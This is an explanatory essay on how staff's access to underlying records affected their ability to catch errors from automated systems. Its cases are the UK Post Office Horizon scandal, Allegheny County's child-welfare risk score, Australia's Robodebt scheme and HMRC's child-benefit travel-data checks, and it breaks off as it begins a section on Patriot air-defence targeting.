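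In an invented example, a branch starts with £10,000, takes in £45,000 and pays out £43,000, so Horizon expects £12,000. If the subpostmaster counts £11,600, the shortfall is £400. A clerk may have given a customer too much change or typed a wrong amount, somebody may have stolen the money, or the £12,000 may be wrong.

The subpostmaster could repeat the count but could not recalculate the expected figure, because the branch had not supplied all the data behind it. The Post Office sent "transaction corrections", which changed a branch's balance when, for example, a bank's records disagreed with Horizon's. Some sales figures came from separate equipment, such as lottery terminals.

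Horizon was also connected to the Post Office's financial accounts, which ran on SAP software. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, explained that the two systems had to be closely integrated so that their figures were "at all times mutually consistent". Accountants need this consistency, but it meant a match between the two systems was not an independent check on either.

### Four receipts for one delivery of cash

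Accountants catch many mistakes through double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two places. Fraser reproduces Worden's example of a farmer who buys a sheep for five shillings. The farmer's list of money goes down by five shillings, the value of his list of sheep goes up by five, and the total stays the same. If the total changes, he has made a mistake and can look for it. Worden pointed out that this check takes much less work than counting the stock.

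Double entry reveals when one half of a transaction is missing, but not when the whole transaction is recorded twice. If the farmer writes down the same purchase again, the money in his accounts falls by another five shillings and the value of his sheep rises by another five. The total is still right, so he will find the mistake only when he counts the sheep or the coins.

A bug at Dalmellington, in Scotland, duplicated transactions. The subpostmaster there ran a main branch and an "outreach" branch, which Computer Weekly describes as basically a branch on a laptop. In October 2015 she took £8,000 from the main branch to the outreach branch and pressed Enter to confirm that it had arrived. Horizon recorded the delivery but left the same screen in place. She pressed Enter three more times, and each time Horizon recorded another £8,000.

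| Times she pressed Enter | Cash received, according to Horizon | Cash she had brought | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Computer Weekly reported that if nobody had noticed the duplicates, they would have appeared as losses for which the subpostmaster was responsible. She had good evidence that they were errors, because the main branch had sent only one delivery and she had carried it herself. The software could have prevented the duplicates by rejecting a second delivery with the same identification number.

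Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 duplicate deliveries at 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of them at the time, so the checks on individual amounts often worked. But nobody had traced the duplicates to a common fault, and each subpostmaster who encountered it had to discover it anew.

Another bug hid discrepancies from subpostmasters. If a user pressed certain keys in a certain order while closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's figures but stayed in the Post Office's central records. According to a table of bugs drawn up for the trial and published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the bug was discovered in 2010 and affected about 60 branch accounts. The Post Office acknowledged the bug.

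Fraser found that the original Horizon was not remotely robust, that the version introduced in 2010 was only slightly better, and that the version in use by the time of the trial was much better. Some shortfalls could have come from mistakes or theft, but the Post Office could not rule out a bug from Horizon's own figures alone.

### What a subpostmaster could do about it

A subpostmaster who doubted a shortfall could start with the branch's transaction records, which were available in the branch for 42 days under the original Horizon and 60 days under the 2010 version. They listed the transactions Horizon had recorded, which helped to find a mistyped amount. They were much less help if the software had recorded a transaction that never happened, or if the mistake was several months old.

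Many subpostmasters who rang the helpline later testified that its staff had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions for clearing a shortfall of about £2,000 and watched it double on the screen.

Until 2005, a subpostmaster could put a disputed sum into the branch's suspense account, which kept it apart from the main balance while somebody investigated. After the Post Office removed this option, subpostmasters had to make up any shortfall at the end of an accounting period with their own money or "settle centrally", which moved the sum to an account where the Post Office treated it as a debt to be collected. The screen had no option for disputing the amount, so subpostmasters who wanted to do so had to choose one of the two forms of settlement and then ring the helpline.

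A subpostmaster who left a shortfall unsettled could not close one accounting period and begin the next. Some entered a cash total that matched Horizon's figure, hoping to find the error later. This kept the branch open but gave the Post Office evidence of false accounting. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

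Horizon recorded the same entry whether a subpostmaster accepted the debt or settled it under protest. Subpostmasters could dispute a shortfall by telephone, but the people who took the call rarely had the means to resolve it, so this was close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

### Who held the detailed records

Fujitsu kept an archive, known as the audit data, for years, and it held much more than the branches could see. The Post Office could request extracts, but had to pay more if it exceeded the number allowed by its contract. Fujitsu's engineers also kept reports of individual incidents and a log of known errors, both of which the inquiry's published table of bugs cites as evidence. With access to them, a subpostmaster could have found out whether another branch had met the same fault.

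| Record or power | Subpostmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent branch transactions | For 42 or 60 days | Yes | Yes |
| Full audit data | No | By request to Fujitsu | Yes |
| Log of known errors | No | Through Fujitsu | Yes |
| Changes to branch accounts | Counter entries and stock and cash totals | Transaction corrections, shown to the branch | Direct changes, sometimes without the branch's knowledge |

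The last entry in the table was the most disputed. Fujitsu's support staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts from their own offices. In the original Horizon, some of these could look as if someone in the branch had entered them. The Post Office denied for years that anybody could do this. In 2015, responding to a BBC *Panorama* programme about the prosecutions, it maintained that nobody could edit the transactions a branch had recorded. It did not concede that Fujitsu had this kind of access until the litigation. Richard Roll, a former member of Fujitsu's support team, described the practice to the court, and Fraser accepted the substance of his evidence.

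Support staff generally made such changes to repair faults. But a repair can introduce a new error, and a subpostmaster who did not know about the repair would look for the cause among the branch's own transactions. Buckingham (2024), in a blog post on the technical side of the case, adds that directly correcting the data draws attention away from the underlying fault and may destroy the information needed to find it.

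Post Office staff understood that altering accounts in this way would look bad. In 2010 they met Fujitsu staff to discuss the bug that had hidden discrepancies from about 60 branches. One proposal was for Fujitsu to write the missing amounts into the branches' accounts. The meeting notes warn that this could raise questions about tampering, and recommend another solution.

### Investigators who started from the same figures

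When the Post Office suspected a problem at a branch, it sent people it called auditors to count the cash and stock. According to Fraser, it might suspend a subpostmaster over what they found. Their count was independent of Horizon, but they compared it with Horizon's figure for what the branch should hold. An auditor at Dalmellington would have found £8,000 where Horizon expected £32,000. A more careful recount would have given the same result because the other £24,000 never existed, and the subpostmaster could not have told investigators where it had gone.

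Helpline staff could explain how to use Horizon but could not examine its software, so they had to pass technical questions to Fujitsu. An earlier judgment, published by the inquiry as *Post Office Group Litigation*, describes how Mrs Stubbs, a subpostmaster with a good record of more than two decades, made "numerous and concerted attempts" to find out how her shortfalls had arisen. Some Post Office staff tried to get her an explanation from Fujitsu. The Post Office did not call any of them as witnesses, so the judge could not establish how much they knew or whether they had heard of other subpostmasters with the same problem.

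The Post Office did have some independent evidence. Banks kept their own records of withdrawals, so comparing these with Horizon could expose a mistake in either. Many transaction corrections arose this way. But no outside organisation had a record of how much cash was in a branch's safe.

Reliance on Horizon explains a helpline adviser's conduct better than that of the Post Office's lawyers and managers, some of whom knew about particular faults. In June 2016 Andrew Parsons, a partner at the Post Office's solicitors, forwarded details of a fault affecting suspense accounts in an email titled *RE Horizon* (Parsons, 2016). He called it "one of the known bugs in Horizon" and proposed describing it in a letter so that "we defuse this allegation". Automation bias does not explain this, because a lawyer who has a list of a system's faults and still defends its figures is doing so by choice.

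### Convictions, deaths and redress

The government set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in 2020 under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. The first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to people and the schemes to compensate them, and leaves the detailed question of blame for later. But he did find that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office continued to maintain that its data were always accurate.

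Williams estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted and that at least 50 to 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* gives a lower figure of about 900 for the convictions that Parliament overturned by legislation in May 2024. The Solicitors Journal's figure of more than 700 is close to the number of cases that the Post Office prosecuted itself. Other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), brought the rest. A minister quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* said the courts had allowed more than 100 appeals before the legislation.

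The number of deaths is less certain. Hyde (2026) wrote in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* in April 2026 that at least seven people had died by suicide. Nine months earlier, Williams had reported that families attributed 13 suicides to Horizon's false shortfalls, six of them among former subpostmasters. He could not make a definite finding about the cause of each death, but considered the connection a real possibility.

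The 555 claimants settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million in December 2019, but most of it went to legal costs and the investors who had financed the case. The government and the Post Office have since run several compensation schemes. By June 2025 these had paid just over £1 billion to more than 7,000 people, while Williams counted about 10,000 eligible claimants. Hyde describes the process as slow and adversarial. Subpostmasters had experienced the original disputes the same way, and some again had to document losses from many years before.

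Since March 2026, the Cabinet Office has tracked the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, listed on its page *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026). A separate police investigation, Operation Olympos, was still under way in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

### The presumption that a computer was working

In England and Wales, a criminal court presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead allowed a computer-produced document as evidence only if the party using it could show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document. That party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use had made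 the document inaccurate.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. The Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change when the commission consulted on it. The repeal took effect in 2000, just as the Post Office was starting to prosecute people on Horizon evidence.

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), explains that a defendant can challenge the presumption by showing that the software may not have worked correctly. The prosecution must then prove that it did. But a subpostmaster who could say only that the money had never existed offered no evidence of a fault, and the evidence that might have supported her was in Fujitsu's archive. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that the burden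 often falls on the party least familiar with the technology.

Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and a judge later sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. Her defence had argued that Horizon was unreliable. The Post Office and Fujitsu had discussed the bug behind the hidden discrepancies at about 60 branches that same year, but the Post Office did not tell her lawyers. The bug may have had no effect on her branch, but evidence of it would have helped her lawyers question the claim that Horizon was reliable. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

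A system's general reliability is a poor guide to whether a disputed shortfall is real. Communications of the ACM writes that Horizon "by and large did its job", but it could have done so and still produced a great many false shortfalls. At 6 million transactions a day, 300 working days produce 1.8 billion transactions a year. If Horizon had recorded only one in 10 million incorrectly, there would have been 180 false entries a year. A witness could then have truthfully told a jury that Horizon was right 99.99999% of the time. That figure would have been of little help to jurors, who needed to know how often a shortfall of the kind in dispute came from a software fault and how often from theft or a clerk's mistake.

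Paul Marshall, a barrister cited by the Solicitors Journal, argues that the Law Commission relied on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. Horizon's subpostmasters could usually see a shortfall, except when the discrepancy was hidden, but they could not see whether software had caused it.

### Attempts to change the presumption

Successive governments defended the presumption mainly on practical grounds. In May 2022 James Cartlidge, a justice minister, said there were no plans to review it because it applied widely and could be challenged, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). Later ministers from both main parties warned that changing it would delay trials and burden prosecutors, since almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence. Baroness Kidron quoted two of them in a speech reproduced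 in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

Magistrates' courts would slow down if the prosecution had to call a software expert in every driving case. The Ministry of Justice therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or automated fraud reports, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. This boundary is hard to draw, because a breathalyser also calculates its result from a sensor's signal.

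The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* gives a second argument for caution. It attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a new rule cannot stop a party from misleading the court. This is true, but the presumption also made it easier for prosecutors not to look for faults. A prosecutor who has to show that a system was working must at least ask its supplier for a list of known faults. Concealing that list would then be much harder to excuse as an oversight.

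The ministry's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025 but had not led to a change in the law by March 2026. On 10 March, the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that a court could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Routine evidence would therefore have remained easy to use, which answers much of the objection about delay. Rules of court would have had to give the parties a reasonable opportunity to dispute the rest.

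During the debate, Lord Arbuthnot read out comparisons that the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of systems, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He remarked that criminal justice in those countries still functioned. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, told the House that the need to remove the presumption was now clear, and asked what had happened to the call for evidence.

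Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would rather change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, than pass legislation. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. She expected new rules and guidance from the CPS, but warned that their value would depend on the detail. Lord Stockwood, a business minister, had also promised to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

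An older case suggests that changing the burden of proof may not be enough. Before Horizon, some subpostmasters used a Post Office program called Capture, which ran on computers that were not networked. In 1998 a court convicted one of its users, Patricia Owen, of stealing £6,000, even though the stricter rule in Section 69 was still in force. In 2024 forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. The body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice sent Owen's case to the Court of Appeal in 2025, 22 years after her death, and in May 2026 the Post Office was contesting the appeal. Arbuthnot argued that Capture's users should not have to appeal individually, because nobody could expect them to have kept their documents for more than 25 years.

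## Welfare agencies whose staff could or could not see the underlying records

Subpostmasters who disputed an accounting shortfall needed records that another company held. Welfare staff are often better placed, because the record that would show an output is wrong may be in a system they already use. That record protects a family only if staff check it before they act and are free to act on what they find. Otherwise the family has to prove the error. Staff's use of records and their freedom to act on them differed greatly among a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a debt-recovery scheme in Australia and a check on child benefit claims in Britain.

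### A child-welfare score that was sometimes wrong

When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. The worker knows what the caller said and can look the family up in the county's data system. The system holds hundreds of items of data on earlier welfare cases, criminal history and other matters, too many to weigh consistently on every call. In August 2016 the county therefore introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which reduces these items to a score from 1 to 20.

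*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool worked. For each child, one statistical model estimated the chance that the county would later place the child outside the home, and a second estimated the chance of another hotline call about the child. The tool ranked each estimate on a 20-point scale and showed the highest score any child in the family received from either model. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

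Some time after the launch, it emerged that some of the database queries feeding the models were returning zero when the true value was higher, so a family with three earlier reports could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. The county disclosed the fault, a step the researchers call unusual, and this let them compare each displayed score with the one the models would have produced from the right data. Below, "correct score" means the score from the right data, although it could still be wrong about the child.

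The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded those in which the worker had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate. Workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

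| Reports after the launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Reports labelled "mandatory" only because of wrong data | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Among reports with the same displayed score, workers screened in those whose score was too low at twice the rate of the others, so they were not going by the screen alone. They screened in about the same share of reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label whatever the displayed score, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

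Later visits suggest that many of these decisions were sound. When workers screened in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers went on to open a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The visits may not be a fully independent check, because the social workers could have read the same family history beforehand.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, so they avoided errors of omission better than errors of commission. Except in the top band, they screened in reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with accurate ones. They also investigated 57% of the families with a false "mandatory" label, compared with 45% for reports in general, though some of those calls may have justified a visit for reasons the score did not cover.

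### Why the call workers did better than the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the records a key reason for these results. A worker who opened the family's file could see the three earlier reports that the query had counted as zero. The file did not depend on the query, so it could reveal the query's errors, but it did depend on the county's data and could not reveal a wrong entry there.

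The workers also had time to look at the records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The tool did not show the data behind its score. Showing it might have led workers to notice the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded them that they did not need to open the file.

These results could have arisen without anyone noticing that a score was wrong. A worker who relied mainly on the call and the file would screen in more families with a troubling history, whatever score was displayed. Families whose scores were too low often had a history that the query missed, and the calls about them may also have sounded more serious. The study cannot separate what workers learned from the records from what they heard on the phone. Some differences between displayed and correct scores also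 came from the county's later updates to its information, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator, rather than from the fault.

Call workers got many individual cases right, but this did not lead anyone to trace the zeros to the faulty queries either. Branch staff had similarly corrected duplicate cash deliveries one at a time.

The study covers decisions from the tool's first 17 months, and the county had fixed the queries by the time it was published in 2020. It shows how staff who already knew the job treated a new score, but not how people who have always worked with a score would treat it.

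### Robodebt and income averaging

The Australian government saved money by no longer having staff examine the records. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared benefit claims with tax records and demanded money back from people it believed it had overpaid. Pilots of the scheme, which critics called Robodebt, began in 2015, and the online system followed in September 2016.

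The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. The overview chapter of its report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, explains the central error. The law set a person's benefit according to what she actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that each employer had paid her, with dates of employment that could be as vague as the whole financial year. When the department had no other information that it accepted, its system spread the total evenly:

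averaged fortnightly income = total pay ÷ number of fortnights in the period the employer gave

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. She claims benefit only while she is out of work and correctly declares no income. Her employer reports the A$26,000 as earned over the whole financial year. The system divides it by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

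To see how this becomes a debt, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. (These rates are invented.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$200 |
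| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200. The department could add a 10% penalty, raising it to A$5,720, although she owes nothing. Checking her payslips would reveal the mistake immediately, but checking the tax office's total would not, because that total is correct. If her employer had reported the correct half-year, the same formula would have produced A$2,000 for each fortnight she worked and no debt.

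Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### What compliance staff could check

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Officers sometimes used averaging, often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their real income.

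Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. That was about 14 times as many per year as officers had been reviewing. The department could not examine that many by hand, and the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so it treated the tax figure as the main evidence and left recipients to disprove it online. It deliberately left the compliance section's telephone number off its letters and told officers to direct people to the website.

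Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to apply to most people by default. Some people who did reply confirmed online that the annual total was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it and charge them with a debt.

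The system also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same employer, it counted the same earnings twice. An officer reading the file might have noticed the duplicated job, but the scheme was meant to avoid having officers read files.

### Staff who objected

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left averaging out and stated, falsely, that the way income was assessed would not change.

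Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, was concerned in 2014 about the lack of testing. According to The New Daily (2023), Collins had worried more about haste than about the law. She told the inquiry that on 8 December 2014 her team was still revising the process it meant to test, yet it had a draft policy proposal two days later.

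Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, objected after seeing how the scheme worked in practice. In February 2017 she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, alleging that Centrelink was in effect "stealing" from its customers. The Royal Commission found that Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them, the Northern Daily Leader reports. Taylor retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded, according to The Canberra Times. Other public servants told the inquiry anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

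Taylor understood the error and reported it to the person with the authority to stop it. But the department ignored objections like hers, so her right to object was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

Some managers relied on summaries they had not checked. One, Ms Harfield, wrote to a superior that the method of assessing income had not changed and that averaging was a last resort. The New Daily (2022) reports that she agreed at the inquiry that this was incorrect, and said others had described the scheme to her that way.

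In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a policy research website's summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The New Daily reports that the government unlawfully recovered more than A$750 million from more than 380,000 people.

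Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission called for genuine consultation with front-line staff on new programmes and for managers to review and answer their feedback. It also recommended that senior officials at Services Australia, the department's successor, spend some time doing front-line work. Better feedback channels would help where managers don't know about a problem, but some of the people behind Robodebt did know. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people referred to it over the scheme. It concluded that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials working on the 2015 proposal (NACC, 2026).

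### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family that moves abroad usually loses its entitlement, but it may have no contact with HMRC between claiming for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday. HMRC used travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find parents who had left without reporting it. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, explains what went wrong.

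The records came mainly from the passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office before a flight. These list everyone due to travel, including those who later cancel or miss the flight. Britain does not currently collect border data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems did not hold its records of people arriving. Home Office analysts therefore looked for claimants who had a flight out and no flight back for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office had warned HMRC that this could justify an enquiry but could not establish where someone lived.

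Several kinds of ordinary travel could make a resident family appear to have emigrated:

- The family booked a trip and cancelled it shortly before departure.
- It flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.
- It flew from Northern Ireland, returned to an airport in the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border.

Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but was too ill to go. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that she received a letter about it two years later. Simon Pilbrow's family flew to Vienna and back through Heathrow for a five-day trip in 2023, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. Gaps in ferry or land-border data cannot explain his case, but the National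 Audit Office also found that some travel records were wrong or belonged to other people.

### The payroll check that HMRC moved

HMRC tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before it contacted anybody, experienced staff looked for each matched claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a parent was still working for a British employer, they dropped the case. Payroll records do not depend on airline passenger lists, so they provided an independent check on the travel data, but this check did not work for parents who were self-employed or had no job.

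The pilot's results show why the travel data needed such a check. HMRC eventually found 2,245 claimants in the sample ineligible. The data also flagged 1,938 people whom HMRC either confirmed as eligible or dropped after the payroll check. They were about 1% of the rest of the sample, but they made up 46% of the matches HMRC investigated because so few people had actually left.

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work for the full launch in August 2025, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and judged the payroll check too complicated for them, because it involves deciding whether a patchy pay record shows genuine employment in Britain. At a workshop in May 2025, staff therefore moved the check to the end of the process, when payments would already have stopped. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and nobody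 formally assessed the risk.

The travel data also unintentionally covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed this only after the launch. As a result, some families had to account for absences that had ended before the child was born.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions and that a member of staff intervened in each suspension. But under the new process, those staff were to stop a payment without first checking the payroll record, which might have shown that the travel data was wrong. In the week beginning 20 October, HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries.

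Families learned by letter that they were under enquiry and that their payments had stopped. They had a month to prove that they lived in Britain, with return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. For trips to most European countries, they also received a form with more than 70 questions. A family that had cancelled its trip two years earlier had no return ticket to send.

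| | Pilot, 2024 | First launch, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, then confirmed eligible or cleared | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |

HMRC learned of the problem from the families. It had no direct measure of their experience, and complaints about child benefit checks in general did not rise, but the number of calls did. According to *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2026), HMRC discovered in mid-October that removing the payroll check had caused harm. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the check, and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

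If HMRC had run this simpler check first, it would have avoided about 38% of the wrongful suspensions. The other 8,829 eligible families would still have lost their payments for a time, but HMRC could have spared nearly all of them by continuing to pay them while it made enquiries.

### The latest figures and the changes in 2026

In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave figures up to 27 July. About 14,400 of the roughly 23,800 families were eligible, 9,300 were not, and 100 cases remained open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 families (90%) were eligible.

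Neither total is exact. HMRC let some families confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably made the check easier to pass. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible. The number of ineligible families fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

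HMRC estimates that the first launch saved £60 million, so the travel data did find many payments that should have ended. It has paid compensation of £3,200 in total, to 51 people. When it resumed in March 2026, it made the following changes:

- Families have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends a payment.
- Staff check payroll records before they contact anybody.
- The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel.
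- HMRC excludes families in Northern Ireland who left through the Republic, and children born after the absence.
- Families no longer need letters from schools or doctors.

HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. Almost half of the 650 or so it had closed concerned ineligible families. The rest still concerned eligible families, but most of these should have kept their payments while they replied. Marks expects the programme to save less than the £350 million first forecast. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC is considering using travel data from a longer period, this time with safeguards against absences that predate the claim.

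### Accurate records put to a new use

Many of the records behind these mistakes were accurate enough for their original purpose. The tax office calculates income tax from a person's total income for the year, so it has little need to know which fortnights they earned it in. A list of expected passengers is useful to border officials before a flight lands, even if a few people on it never board.

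The errors came from the inferences agencies drew when they matched these records with benefit claims. The Australian department assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year. HMRC's process treated the lack of a recorded return flight as enough reason to stop a payment. Checking the original records for typing mistakes would not have exposed either error. Staff needed to know how the data had been compiled, for example that a date range was only the employer's default, or that a list covered flights but not ferries.

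Matching software also has to identify records that refer to the same person or employer. Errors in this step caused both Robodebt's duplicated jobs and HMRC's misattributed journeys.

HMRC can accept that a family never flew to Portugal and restore its payments, but the same recorded journey can trigger another enquiry unless somebody sends the correction back to the source of the data. Marks says HMRC plans to prevent repeat investigations of the same family. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is considering using the travel data for the benefits it administers, and it would also need to know about the correction.

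### What the comparison can and cannot prove

| | Allegheny County, 2016–17 | Robodebt, 2015–19 | Child benefit, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff saw before acting | The score, the call and the family's records | Often nothing, because the system raised the debt | The travel match, but no payroll check |
| What staff could change | The decision to investigate, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Very little, and they had to direct people online | They could suspend or restore payments |
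| Who had to establish the facts | The county, by visiting the family | The recipient | The family, after its payments had stopped |

Of the three groups of staff, call workers in Allegheny County had the best access to records, and only they are known from good evidence to have made frequent, sensible overrides. But the systems differed in many other ways. The Allegheny fault affected some scores, most of them slightly, while averaging was wrong in principle for anybody with irregular earnings. The county had a limited number of investigators and wanted to choose which families they should visit, whereas both benefit schemes had savings targets. The call workers were also experienced, while HMRC's staff were temporary.

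The three sources also share no common error rate, because they measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared thousands of decisions with scores that they could recalculate. The Royal Commission and the National Audit Office investigated programmes that had already caused a scandal, and they counted the people harmed rather than the errors that individual officers caught.

Comparing HMRC's pilot with its first launch removes some of these differences, since the agency, the benefit and the source of the travel data were the same. The pilot had the payroll check and experienced staff, and a smaller share of its suspensions fell on eligible families (39%, against 59%). But HMRC had also changed the form, the period of the data and later the standard of proof, so the payroll check cannot account for the whole difference. And 39% is still high for staff who had consulted the records.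 The payroll system could not clear a parent who had no job, and HMRC's rule was to suspend first whenever doubt remained.

An agency could measure more directly how much access to records helps staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately showing staff wrong scores in real child-protection cases would be unethical. But HMRC could give the same travel matches to two groups of staff, let only one group see payroll records, and keep paying every family until it had established the facts. It could then count the eligible families whose payments each group would have stopped.

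## Military targeting with Patriot and the Maven Smart System

An air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether an approaching object is a missile, and if it is one, waiting could kill them. HMRC, by contrast, could have kept paying a family while its staff checked whether the parents had left the country. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system twice shot down allied aircraft they had mistaken for missiles, killing three airmen.

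Patriot's radar follows each object in the air as a "track", and its software decides what the object is. Operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the 2003 accidents.

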